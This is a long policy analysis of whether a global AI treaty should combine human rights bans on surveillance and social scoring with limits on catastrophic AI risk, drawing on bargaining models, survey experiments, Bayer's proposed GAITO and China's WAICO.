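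American cities' bans on facial recognition differ in what they cover. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, found that some prevent officials from using information produced by someone else's system, while others cover only the city's own purchase or use. Some make clear whether they cover donated technology, which matters because companies sometimes give systems to governments and so avoid public scrutiny. An inspector checking compliance would therefore need contracts, gift records and data-sharing agreements, which tests of a frontier model would not reveal.

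### Backing the same rule for different reasons

A combined campaign can bring different groups together. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks. They included people from frontier AI companies, national AI safety institutes, civil society and UNESCO. Their attendance shows that the two camps are willing to talk, but a treaty requires them to support the same text.

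In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle a practical question without settling the disagreement behind it. Such agreements suit cases where action is urgent and the parties are unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what this approach has made possible.

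Stix and Maas apply the idea to the divide between researchers who worry about present harms from AI and those who worry about more advanced systems. The first group would support a rule against opaque AI tools that let the authorities shape what people see and believe, because such tools already threaten privacy and political independence. The second group might support the same rule because a future regime could use these tools to make its own values permanent. The groups could therefore agree on the rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Stix and Maas expect similar overlaps on disinformation and on military AI, where both groups had already worked together.

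This differs from issue linkage because both sides want the same rule, so neither has to be compensated for accepting it. Both camps can support a ban on autonomous weapons and some limits on surveillance on their merits. A ban on social scoring offers much less to someone concerned only about self-replicating AI, so a package covering both issues would still depend on a trade. The paper therefore supports the overlapping provisions well but gives little support for bundling everything.

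Stix and Maas also warn that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far the parties agree. Suppose inspectors proposed to monitor the messages of everyone with access to a dangerous biological model. Supporters who wanted the treaty to prevent a pandemic might approve, but those who wanted it to stop surveillance would be appalled. Another danger is that a hasty agreement cuts short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. Stix and Maas think the worst result is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and changes nothing. They recommend agreeing on concrete measures instead, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

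Stix and Maas's historical evidence for unity is suggestive. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas argue, missed a chance to influence policy. But a few chosen cases cannot show how much unity mattered, and the missile scientists were united behind a narrow aim.

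### Whether extra policies increase public support

Climate policy offers a better test of whether a broader package wins supporters. For *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) surveyed a representative sample of 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. In their conjoint experiment on bundling, each person chose between two policy packages three times, which gave 14,856 packages to analyse. The packages varied at random in their social programme, economic programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and party sponsorship, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a package's chance of being chosen.

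| Addition to the climate package | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | +6 |

Each effect is measured against a package with no social programme, or no economic one. The effects are large, although cost mattered more. Raising a household's monthly energy bill by $55 instead of $10 reduced support by 21 points. Responses also differed by party, which the average doesn't show. Health insurance and free tuition attracted Democrats but put off Republicans, while affordable housing and the minimum wage had no clear effect on Republicans.

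The results of a later experiment were much less favourable to bundling. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, divided 2,521 American adults into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own, and each of the others rated the same policies with one kind of addition. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), adding economic redistribution changed average support by 0.00 and adding infrastructure changed it by −0.01. Adding social justice policies, such as a commission to monitor effects on marginalised communities, reduced support by 0.05. This addition lowered conservatives' support for the climate policies without significantly raising liberals' support.

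Bergquist and colleagues made people choose between two packages, even if they disliked both, so their results show which additions make a package more attractive than its rival. Marshall and colleagues instead asked how strongly people supported a policy, which is closer to deciding whether to have it at all. Marshall's team also tested different additions, on a sample divided equally between liberals and conservatives. Together, the results suggest that bundling helps when the addition is popular in itself and does not repel people who already support the main policy. Neither team tested AI rules, so a surveillance ban may or may not meet those conditions.

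Even a large gain in support among Americans would be weak evidence that governments would join a treaty, because a treaty can fail if one essential state stays out. American voters cannot make up for China's refusal, and in many states the public has little say over the police and intelligence agencies that a surveillance ban would restrict. Domestic rules can also let a minority block a treaty. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one, so a provision that pleased Democrats and repelled Republicans could prevent approval even if it raised the treaty's average public support.

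### How long an omitted issue would have to wait

Supporters of a combined treaty fear that governments which settled the catastrophic risks first would then lose interest in the human rights issues. One reason comes from Stix and Maas, who argue that people can choose how to describe a policy field's problems and which instruments to use while the field is young. Later, institutions and interests form around those early choices and become hard to change. A treaty on catastrophic risks alone might establish that AI diplomacy covers laboratories and weapons and leaves surveillance to each state.

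The early nuclear age shows how long it can take to make up for a missed chance. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty until 1972. Governments did agree on other nuclear limits in between, including a partial test ban in 1963, but these covered far less than the Baruch Plan would have. This history supports the claim that openings are rare, but it does not suggest that negotiators should respond by asking for more, especially because broader talks take longer.

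Being left out of an agreement would harm the rights cause less than the effort to prevent catastrophic risk, because rights advocates can also win protections by other means. San Francisco banned its officials from using facial recognition in 2019, and the European Union has prohibited social scoring and several other uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. ARTICLE 19 also describes routes through courts, regulators and pressure on companies, which it regards as complementary to a campaign for red lines. There are fewer alternatives to an international limit on self-replicating AI, since one laboratory anywhere could endanger everyone.

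Rights advocates can reply that these victories are fragile. Some American cities have reversed their bans, and others allow facial recognition in criminal investigations, where a mistake can put someone in prison. In Europe, negotiators weakened the restrictions on biometric surveillance that Parliament had voted for. A treaty would make such retreats harder. It would also help people whose governments will never pass a ban, but only if those governments sign it.

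### Fairness as a reason to comply

The premise about fairness is plausible, but advocates have offered little evidence for it. Wang cites analysts at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, who think limits that reduce risk can build public trust. But public trust is different from compliance by governments or companies.

Protecting human rights could help enforce the treaty's limits on catastrophic risk. International inspectors can't be everywhere, so they depend on employees, journalists and local organisations to report breaches. These people have more reason to defend a treaty that also protects them. A surveillance ban might help them report breaches, because an engineer who wants to reveal an illegal training run needs a way to do so without the government reading her messages. This is a substantive link between a rights provision and a catastrophic-risk provision, and it holds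 whether or not anyone thinks the treaty is fair.

Whether human rights clauses improve compliance by making a treaty seem fairer depends on whose sense of fairness counts. Citizens may think a treaty fairer if it stops the police from tracking them, but a government that tracks its citizens may see the same clause as interference and comply less willingly with the whole treaty. Limits on frontier AI depend on compliance by a few companies and the states that host them, and it is not obvious that a ban on social scoring would make any of them more willing to comply.

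### The objection from rights advocates

Some of the strongest opposition to catastrophic-risk language comes from people who care about rights. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about the end of civilisation to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms. He contrasts them with the tobacco industry, which asked for more research into present harm. He says AI companies can make current problems look small and then claim that only they can control what they have built. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in September 2023 and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, he says, she was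 pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar complaint in *Scientific American* in 2023. In another version of the complaint, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the global North of trying to minimise future suffering while ignoring suffering that already exists, though it does not dismiss existential risk entirely.

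If this objection is right, rights groups that join a combined campaign could lend their reputation to an agenda that pushes their own aside. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the objection in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes of AI such as bias, job losses and catastrophe.

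The existential-risk headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose in the first study, by 0.18. The second study produced the result most favourable to the critics: ratings of how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the third and largest study, the estimate was +0.11, not distinguishable from zero. Participants in that study thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

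These results are good evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But Kayser-Bril's main claim is about politicians and companies. A minister has limited staff and time, and could assign them to catastrophic risk without caring any less about discrimination. Showing people a few headlines in an online survey cannot test that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, and concludes that the effect on institutions, funding and regulatory attention is still an open question.

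Defenders of existential-risk research have also questioned the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. It concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. That is a fair reply about what people should care about, but time on a summit agenda is still limited.

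Subjects other than catastrophic risk can also push rights aside. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* reports that evidence on human rights got much less space than other perspectives at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where the emphasis was increasingly on innovation. Keeping extinction out of the discussion would not by itself have given rights more space.

Kayser-Bril's objection can support a combined treaty. If governments neglect present harms when they discuss catastrophe, a treaty on catastrophe alone gives them a better excuse to do so than a combined one would. But a combined treaty helps only if its rights provisions are binding. If it set enforceable limits on laboratories but mentioned human dignity only in the preamble, governments and companies could claim credit for protecting rights while doing almost nothing.

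## The case for a narrow agreement on catastrophic risk first

Judit Bayer, a legal scholar who works on human rights, makes one of the clearest arguments for leaving human rights out of the first global AI treaty. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), Bayer suggests a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) whose sole aim would be to prevent a worldwide catastrophe.

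Bayer places states on two scales, one from liberal to illiberal government and the other from serving companies and elites to serving public welfare. Western Europe and the United States are close on the first scale but further apart on the second, so even allies would struggle to agree on rules about jobs or freedoms. She would therefore start from "level zero", an aim that every state and major company could accept. She compares an AI that escapes control to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to put aside their feuds.

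GAITO would watch for signs of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), set basic safety requirements, and respond when a system misbehaves. Its founding text would not refer to human rights or constitutional values. Once GAITO was working, members could add optional protocols on social questions.

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* is a similar plan, but Bayer wrote it too, so it is not independent support. It explicitly excludes privacy and bias from the organisation's first mandate, though it lets regional groups, such as the EU or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, adopt stricter standards among themselves from the start.

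Both plans assume that states share an interest in survival but not in rights, that a quick agreement is worth more than a broad one, and that a body with a narrow mandate can broaden it later.

### A danger that rivals share

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished without endorsing, offers evidence of a shared interest in survival. It finds the same four worries in many countries: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Governments have also begun to choose similar tools. A South Korean law, a Chinese technical framework and an American draft bill all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations or more.

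The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants a global compact limited to these four risks. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch in Geneva, says the heads of major humanitarian and civil-society organisations backed the report's recommendations. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* also supports the compact, and points out that states have recently agreed on UN treaties covering cybercrime and the oceans despite their rivalries.

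But governments that fear the same thing may still refuse to limit themselves. The American executive order that the Forbes article offers as a template is voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that collective security will be the hardest to agree on of four tasks for global AI governance, which include setting common standards and sharing benefits. States and companies are competing for the rewards of AI, and each would like the others to slow down. The paper expects more success with early warning, similar to international cooperation on tracking dangerous asteroids. The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents fits that prediction. The shared interest in survival is therefore better evidence that states will exchange warnings than that they will accept prohibitions.

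One of the four risks, mass manipulation, also raises a dispute about rights. To forbid it, governments would have to define it, and some of them treat criticism as foreign manipulation. The Carnegie paper notes that Chinese rules from 2023 restrict chatbot output related to "subversion of state power". Negotiators who wanted to avoid arguments about free speech would have to drop manipulation and keep the other three.

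Bayer concedes that even her minimal aim involves value judgements. It rests on the belief that human life and civilisation are worth protecting, and it conflicts with the interests of a company that would accept a small chance of extinction for a likely profit. This does little to weaken her argument, because she needs values that states share, and hardly any government would reject these.

A better objection is that states also share the language of human rights. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, cite 2024 General Assembly resolutions as evidence that UN members want AI to be consistent with human rights. Governments that accepted language on human rights in a resolution could probably accept it in a preamble. Bayer's reasoning is a good argument against including an enforceable surveillance ban in the treaty, but it doesn't explain why the treaty should omit any mention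 of rights.

The omission could matter because Bayer wants GAITO to license application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Anyone who broke the rules could lose access. She acknowledges that some states might want to use this control for other purposes, and hopes regional agreements would stop them. If a government tried to have an opposition newspaper cut off, the newspaper would have little to appeal to under a treaty without any rights language. Even a narrow treaty would therefore need limits on its enforcement powers.

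### Engineers and governments

Bayer also argues that international bodies cooperate better when they do not discuss values. Her main example is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards.

Manufacturers follow the IEEE's standard for wireless networks because their products sell better when they work with everyone else's. A company that secretly departed from the standard would mostly hurt itself, whereas a laboratory that secretly broke a limit on self-improving AI might get ahead of its rivals. The IEEE's success is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a treaty that restrains them.

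In her second paper, Bayer compares four organisations and classifies the IEEE's enforcement as voluntary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has a binding legal system, are closer to what an AI treaty would need. But she finds that bodies with enforcement powers are often politicised and inefficient. Leaving human rights out of the treaty would not remove those difficulties.

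Bayer's API licences are meant to provide enforcement without relying on governments to punish one another. They would work best against customers who rent a powerful model over the internet. She lists unregistered connections, copied interfaces and closed systems as ways around them. A laboratory testing a self-improving model on its own computers would not need a public connection, so the licences could fail to cover one of the dangers GAITO exists to prevent.

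### Speed and small groups

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre, said in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026) that AI is developing "much faster than our ability to regulate it". A treaty that took ten years to negotiate could therefore arrive too late.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use trade talks as an example of how long negotiations can become. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks lasted about eleven times as long but also had more than six times as many participants, so the comparison doesn't show how much time a government would save by removing issues from the agenda.

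In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, the political scientist David Victor (2006) argues for limiting the key agreements to the countries that matter most. He accepts Underdal's pessimism about talks in which every state must consent, and cites the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as an example. In *The New Politics of Climate Change*, he also draws on the history of economic cooperation to recommend more flexible legal instruments than the binding universal treaties that UN climate talks had pursued.

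Victor's argument for small groups suits catastrophic-risk limits much better than rights bans. Only a few states host laboratories that can build the most powerful models, so an agreement between them could cover most of the danger. But police in almost every state could use surveillance software, and no small group of countries can restrain them all. The argument does not directly favour a narrow agenda, though, because a small group could still negotiate a broad agreement.

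*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some proposals describe a bilateral treaty as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI gives priority to the United States and China, followed by the EU. A treaty between the United States and China might have depth despite low participation, and it would exclude the governments most likely to ask for rights bans.

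Bayer's case for a quick agreement is in tension with her case that one is possible. She expects governments to think they give up little by compromising, because the catastrophe is distant, but speed matters most if the catastrophe is near. As it seems nearer, governments have more reason to act, but they also have more to lose from limits, which would restrict systems that their companies are about to build or sell.

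Villalobos and Maas warn that a treaty produced by pressure and rushed compromises could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. A broad treaty could have the same problem, and it would contain more rules to get wrong.

### Whether a narrow body can grow

The Forbes article claims that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with practical measures against particular risks and expanded from there. For example, states approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded the agency's mandate, as Scholefield and colleagues note. Bayer expects GAITO to develop as the United Nations did.

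The IAEA grew by doing more within its original subject, nuclear energy, so its growth is weaker evidence that a body for preventing AI disasters would later take on police surveillance. The United Nations is also a poor precedent for adding rights later, because its 1945 Charter already named respect for human rights among the organisation's purposes.

Even protocols on a treaty's original subject can take a decade or more. Villalobos and Maas measured the gaps between the dates when framework conventions and their protocols entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol came 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer entered into force only four months after its parent convention.

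Bayer's design adds another obstacle by giving governments a veto over the organisation's basic ethical standards. A state that practised mass surveillance could keep a ban on it out of the common rules and then decline to sign an optional protocol. GAITO's growth would probably produce a rights protocol among states already willing to accept one.

A strong narrow body might even discourage rights rules elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO. If an AI safety treaty required computing companies to keep detailed records on their customers, governments negotiating a privacy treaty might be equally reluctant to challenge it.

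### What happens after the limits are settled

Rights-promoting states could tolerate a delay if they could still bargain for surveillance bans later. The earlier example shows why they might not be able to. In it, A and B build frontier AI and C promotes human rights. B gains 3 from the catastrophic-risk limits and would lose 5 from full surveillance bans, so a package can include bans at up to 0.6 of full strength. At that strength, C gains 4.4.

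But if the three parties sign the limits first, B already has its gain of 3. When C later proposes the same bans, B would lose 3 by accepting them and get nothing in return. B will refuse them, and would refuse weaker ones too. C keeps its gain of 2 from the limits but misses the extra 2.4 that the package would have brought.

B might not believe C's threat to leave the limits, because C benefits from them too. If C foresees this, it has a reason to refuse the limits until B accepts the bans. Trying to save time by dealing with catastrophe first could then cause a delay.

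The sequencing problem arises only if A and B need something from C. If they do not, C has no leverage to lose by joining a narrow treaty.

Bayer expects an early agreement to have the opposite effect, because it would give states a basis for cooperating on other subjects. States that had inspected each other's laboratories for years would know whether their rivals kept their promises. They would also have a permanent staff, regular meetings and officials who knew one another.

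Trust could make a later deal possible even though C had used up its original leverage. Suppose 3 of B's loss of 5 comes from a fear that inspectors would spy on its police, and years of honest inspections remove that fear. B would then lose 2 from full bans, and A would lose 1. If the numbers stood for money, C could compensate both with 3 and keep 1 of the 4 it gains from full bans. Before the inspections, C would have had to pay 6, more than its gain.

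So trust helps if B's objection is mainly suspicion and C can compensate B for the rest. Trust helps much less if B wants to watch its own citizens and knows exactly what a ban would take away, because a record of successful laboratory inspections would not change what B wants.

C could also try to keep some leverage for later. Computing-power thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve, and one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet at least once a year to revise them. If each revision needed C's consent, C could bring up surveillance every time. A sunset clause, under which the limits expire unless members renew them, would give C a similar opportunity. But protection against catastrophe would then repeatedly depend on a dispute about policing.

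### Two agendas in separate instruments

Governments could negotiate on human rights and catastrophic risk at the same time, in separate instruments, and let each state join the ones it accepts.

Something like this has already happened at summits. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain concentrated on extreme risks while the UN, the OECD and the G20 worked on wider social questions and on sharing AI's benefits. Europe also has a separate rights treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. Villalobos and Maas note that the convention pays less attention to the risks of advanced models, and that states outside the original group can join only if all the parties agree.

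A regime complex is a collection of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the rest. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that AI governance will take this form because scientific advice, common standards, benefit-sharing and security need institutions with different members. A dispute over one of these areas would not have to stop work on the others.

Cihon and colleagues see the same advantage, since powerful states might join parts of a programme that they would reject as a whole, but they also identify drawbacks. Small states and civil-society groups lack the resources to attend every meeting, and powerful states can move an issue to whichever forum suits them. Separate treaties can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so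 created a problem for the climate regime. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. An AI safety treaty that required companies to identify their customers could similarly conflict with a privacy treaty.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention that would cover AI broadly. It would include detailed obligations and verification where states already agreed, and leave disputed subjects to protocols. To prevent endless delay, it would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Villalobos and Maas fear that without a broad convention, the United States and its allies might write one treaty on model safety while China led developing countries in writing another on sharing benefits.

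Their deadlines would help rights advocates get a meeting, but a government can negotiate on time and still refuse to agree. A firmer arrangement would link the protocols to something governments want. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets or to some of the benefits of AI depend on compliance with the treaty. If access depended on accepting a surveillance protocol as well as the safety rules, the convention would in effect become a package deal, with the same risk of driving states away.

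Without such a condition, separate instruments prevent some useful trades. In the invented example, A and B would sign the limits but refuse the rights bans, and nobody would offer D, the group of developing countries, the development provisions it wants. Separation therefore leaves the states that build frontier AI better off, and the other two worse off, than the package that all four would join. D would also remain outside the limits, which would matter if a laboratory could move there.

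Trades between the two treaties are even harder when their memberships differ, because a state willing to offer something in return for a concession may not belong to the body where another state could make it. Governments could address this by making each treaty conditional on the other, but then a deadlock over surveillance could delay the safety treaty, which separating them is supposed to prevent.

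Rights provisions would lose less of their value than catastrophic-risk limits would if essential states did not join. A surveillance treaty without the United States or China could still protect people in the countries that joined. Rights-promoting states may therefore reasonably choose a separate treaty if they mainly want to bind themselves and willing partners. If they want to change how the frontier states treat their own citizens, they would give up one of the few things they could offer in return by choosing a separate treaty.

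## Whether rights provisions bring in Global South governments

Supporters of a combined treaty expect rights provisions to attract governments in the Global South, but Renata Dwan remembers UN talks in which those governments mostly had other priorities. Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024. In a late 2026 interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, she said that civil-society groups, Western countries and their allies first presented AI as mainly a human rights issue. Some developing countries replied that they wanted to discuss access, training and using AI to speed up development, which recession and the COVID-19 pandemic had slowed.

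During the talks on the Compact, developing countries also asked whether safety was "a way to prevent access" to a powerful technology, and some feared a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan thinks these attitudes have begun to change, and that governments increasingly agree that they need to discuss safety and risk management.

This is one negotiator's recollection, and she did not say which countries took which side. It also describes what governments wanted to discuss, not what they would refuse to sign. A government might care more about computing power than about a surveillance ban and still be content with both. But if rights provisions were a strong attraction, more of these governments would probably have asked for them.

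The UN's summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026 showed the growing agreement on safety. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that she also wanted AI laboratories to pay if one of their agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and a way to switch off the systems her government bought. A state without a frontier laboratory can therefore want protection against uncontrolled AI even if a treaty offers it nothing on surveillance.

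But governments may mean different things by safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only from the most advanced models (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports Gill's point that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government that asks for AI safety may mainly want an incident response team, which it could get without anybody agreeing to limit self-replicating models.

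### How researchers mapped the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an international organisation around the demand for development. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international AI instruments and institutions, a month before governments signed its founding agreement. The researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

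They read each body's statement of purpose and scored its emphasis on a set of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of these principles make up an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2, for a body concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one that mentions neither and fully emphasises the rest. The researchers separately scored each body's openness to members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership, and its emphasis on closing the global gap in AI, from 0 to 2.

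| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Emphasis on the AI gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
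| ASEAN guide | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Seoul summit declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

All eight Western-led or like-minded bodies have negative scores, and none makes the AI gap a central concern, while six of the other seven do. The researchers conclude that only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative behind it combine universal membership with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development. That conclusion depends partly on the cutoff for a "strong" leaning, since the UNESCO Recommendation is also universal and scores only half a point less than the Chinese initiative. The researchers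 expect WAICO to become a second centre of AI governance that attracts states unwilling to pass a test of shared values.

The index adds rights and safety together, which is the main difficulty in applying it to a combined treaty. A high score cannot show whether a group of governments gives little weight to surveillance bans, to catastrophic-risk limits, or to both. It also does not show that rights are missing. An instrument that fully emphasised all five principles would score 3 − 2 = +1, the same as UNESCO's. The African Union's +1.5 could come from full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and rights, with half marks for safety.

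Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose the two axes in advance, had not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores, and covered 15 of the more than one hundred bodies in the field. They also judged WAICO by its stated intentions, while some of the bodies they compared it with already had negotiated legal texts. Early declarations tend to be broad, so WAICO's position could change as it adopts rules.

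### Who signed, and what China offers

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists 10 African and 12 Asian countries, and the others include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The African signatories include Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. By November there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

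Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would mostly attract developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Both predictions look right so far. Only three of WAICO's original 29 members (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to the Partnership. The first prediction was fairly safe, however, because there were already reports about which regions China had invited.

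The signatures show that many governments will join an AI organisation that does not make them ban surveillance, but not that they would refuse to join one that did. Joining WAICO also seems to require little. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an agreement based on the purposes of the UN Charter, a "people-centered approach" and the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and equitable. The Charter's purposes include respect for human rights, which gives WAICO a distant connection to those rights, but its members did not have to accept a rights-based ban to join.

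Kenya and South Africa signed this agreement and, two months later, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for control of frontier models. Neither text bans social scoring or mass surveillance, so two influential African governments joined a Chinese initiative and a European one without needing a rights provision to persuade them. But neither initiative imposes binding limits on AI, so the signatures are weaker evidence of what would persuade these governments to accept such limits.

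Other governments have been more selective. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India stayed out of WAICO. In Southeast Asia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were among the first 29 signatories, but the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam were not. Singapore did sign the leaders' call. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues that most of the world is refusing to choose between the great powers and is building its own mixture of rules. The report is based on 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024, drawn from the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. The United States and China belong to both the G20 and APEC, so the sample does not cleanly separate the Global South's views from theirs.

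The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that he also promised cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help for 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, the training places come to roughly eight per country each year, which is useful for a small ministry but far from enough to staff a national testing laboratory.

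Xi made the offer to developing countries in general. Training that China gives to members and non-members alike is not a club good in the terms of the earlier bargaining models, so it gives a government little reason to join WAICO. Some members want more than training. At WAICO's first summit, Iran asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran also proposed a department of AI ethics, which shows how easily a government can support ethical language without accepting restrictions on its police.

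### What governments have accepted on rights

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the Global Call cites. It opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, and Dwan describes it as the set of AI principles that states have endorsed most widely. It is the broadest evidence for rights provisions because it shows that nearly every government in the Global South has accepted the principle behind the rights bans. That makes the bans harder to dismiss as a Western demand.

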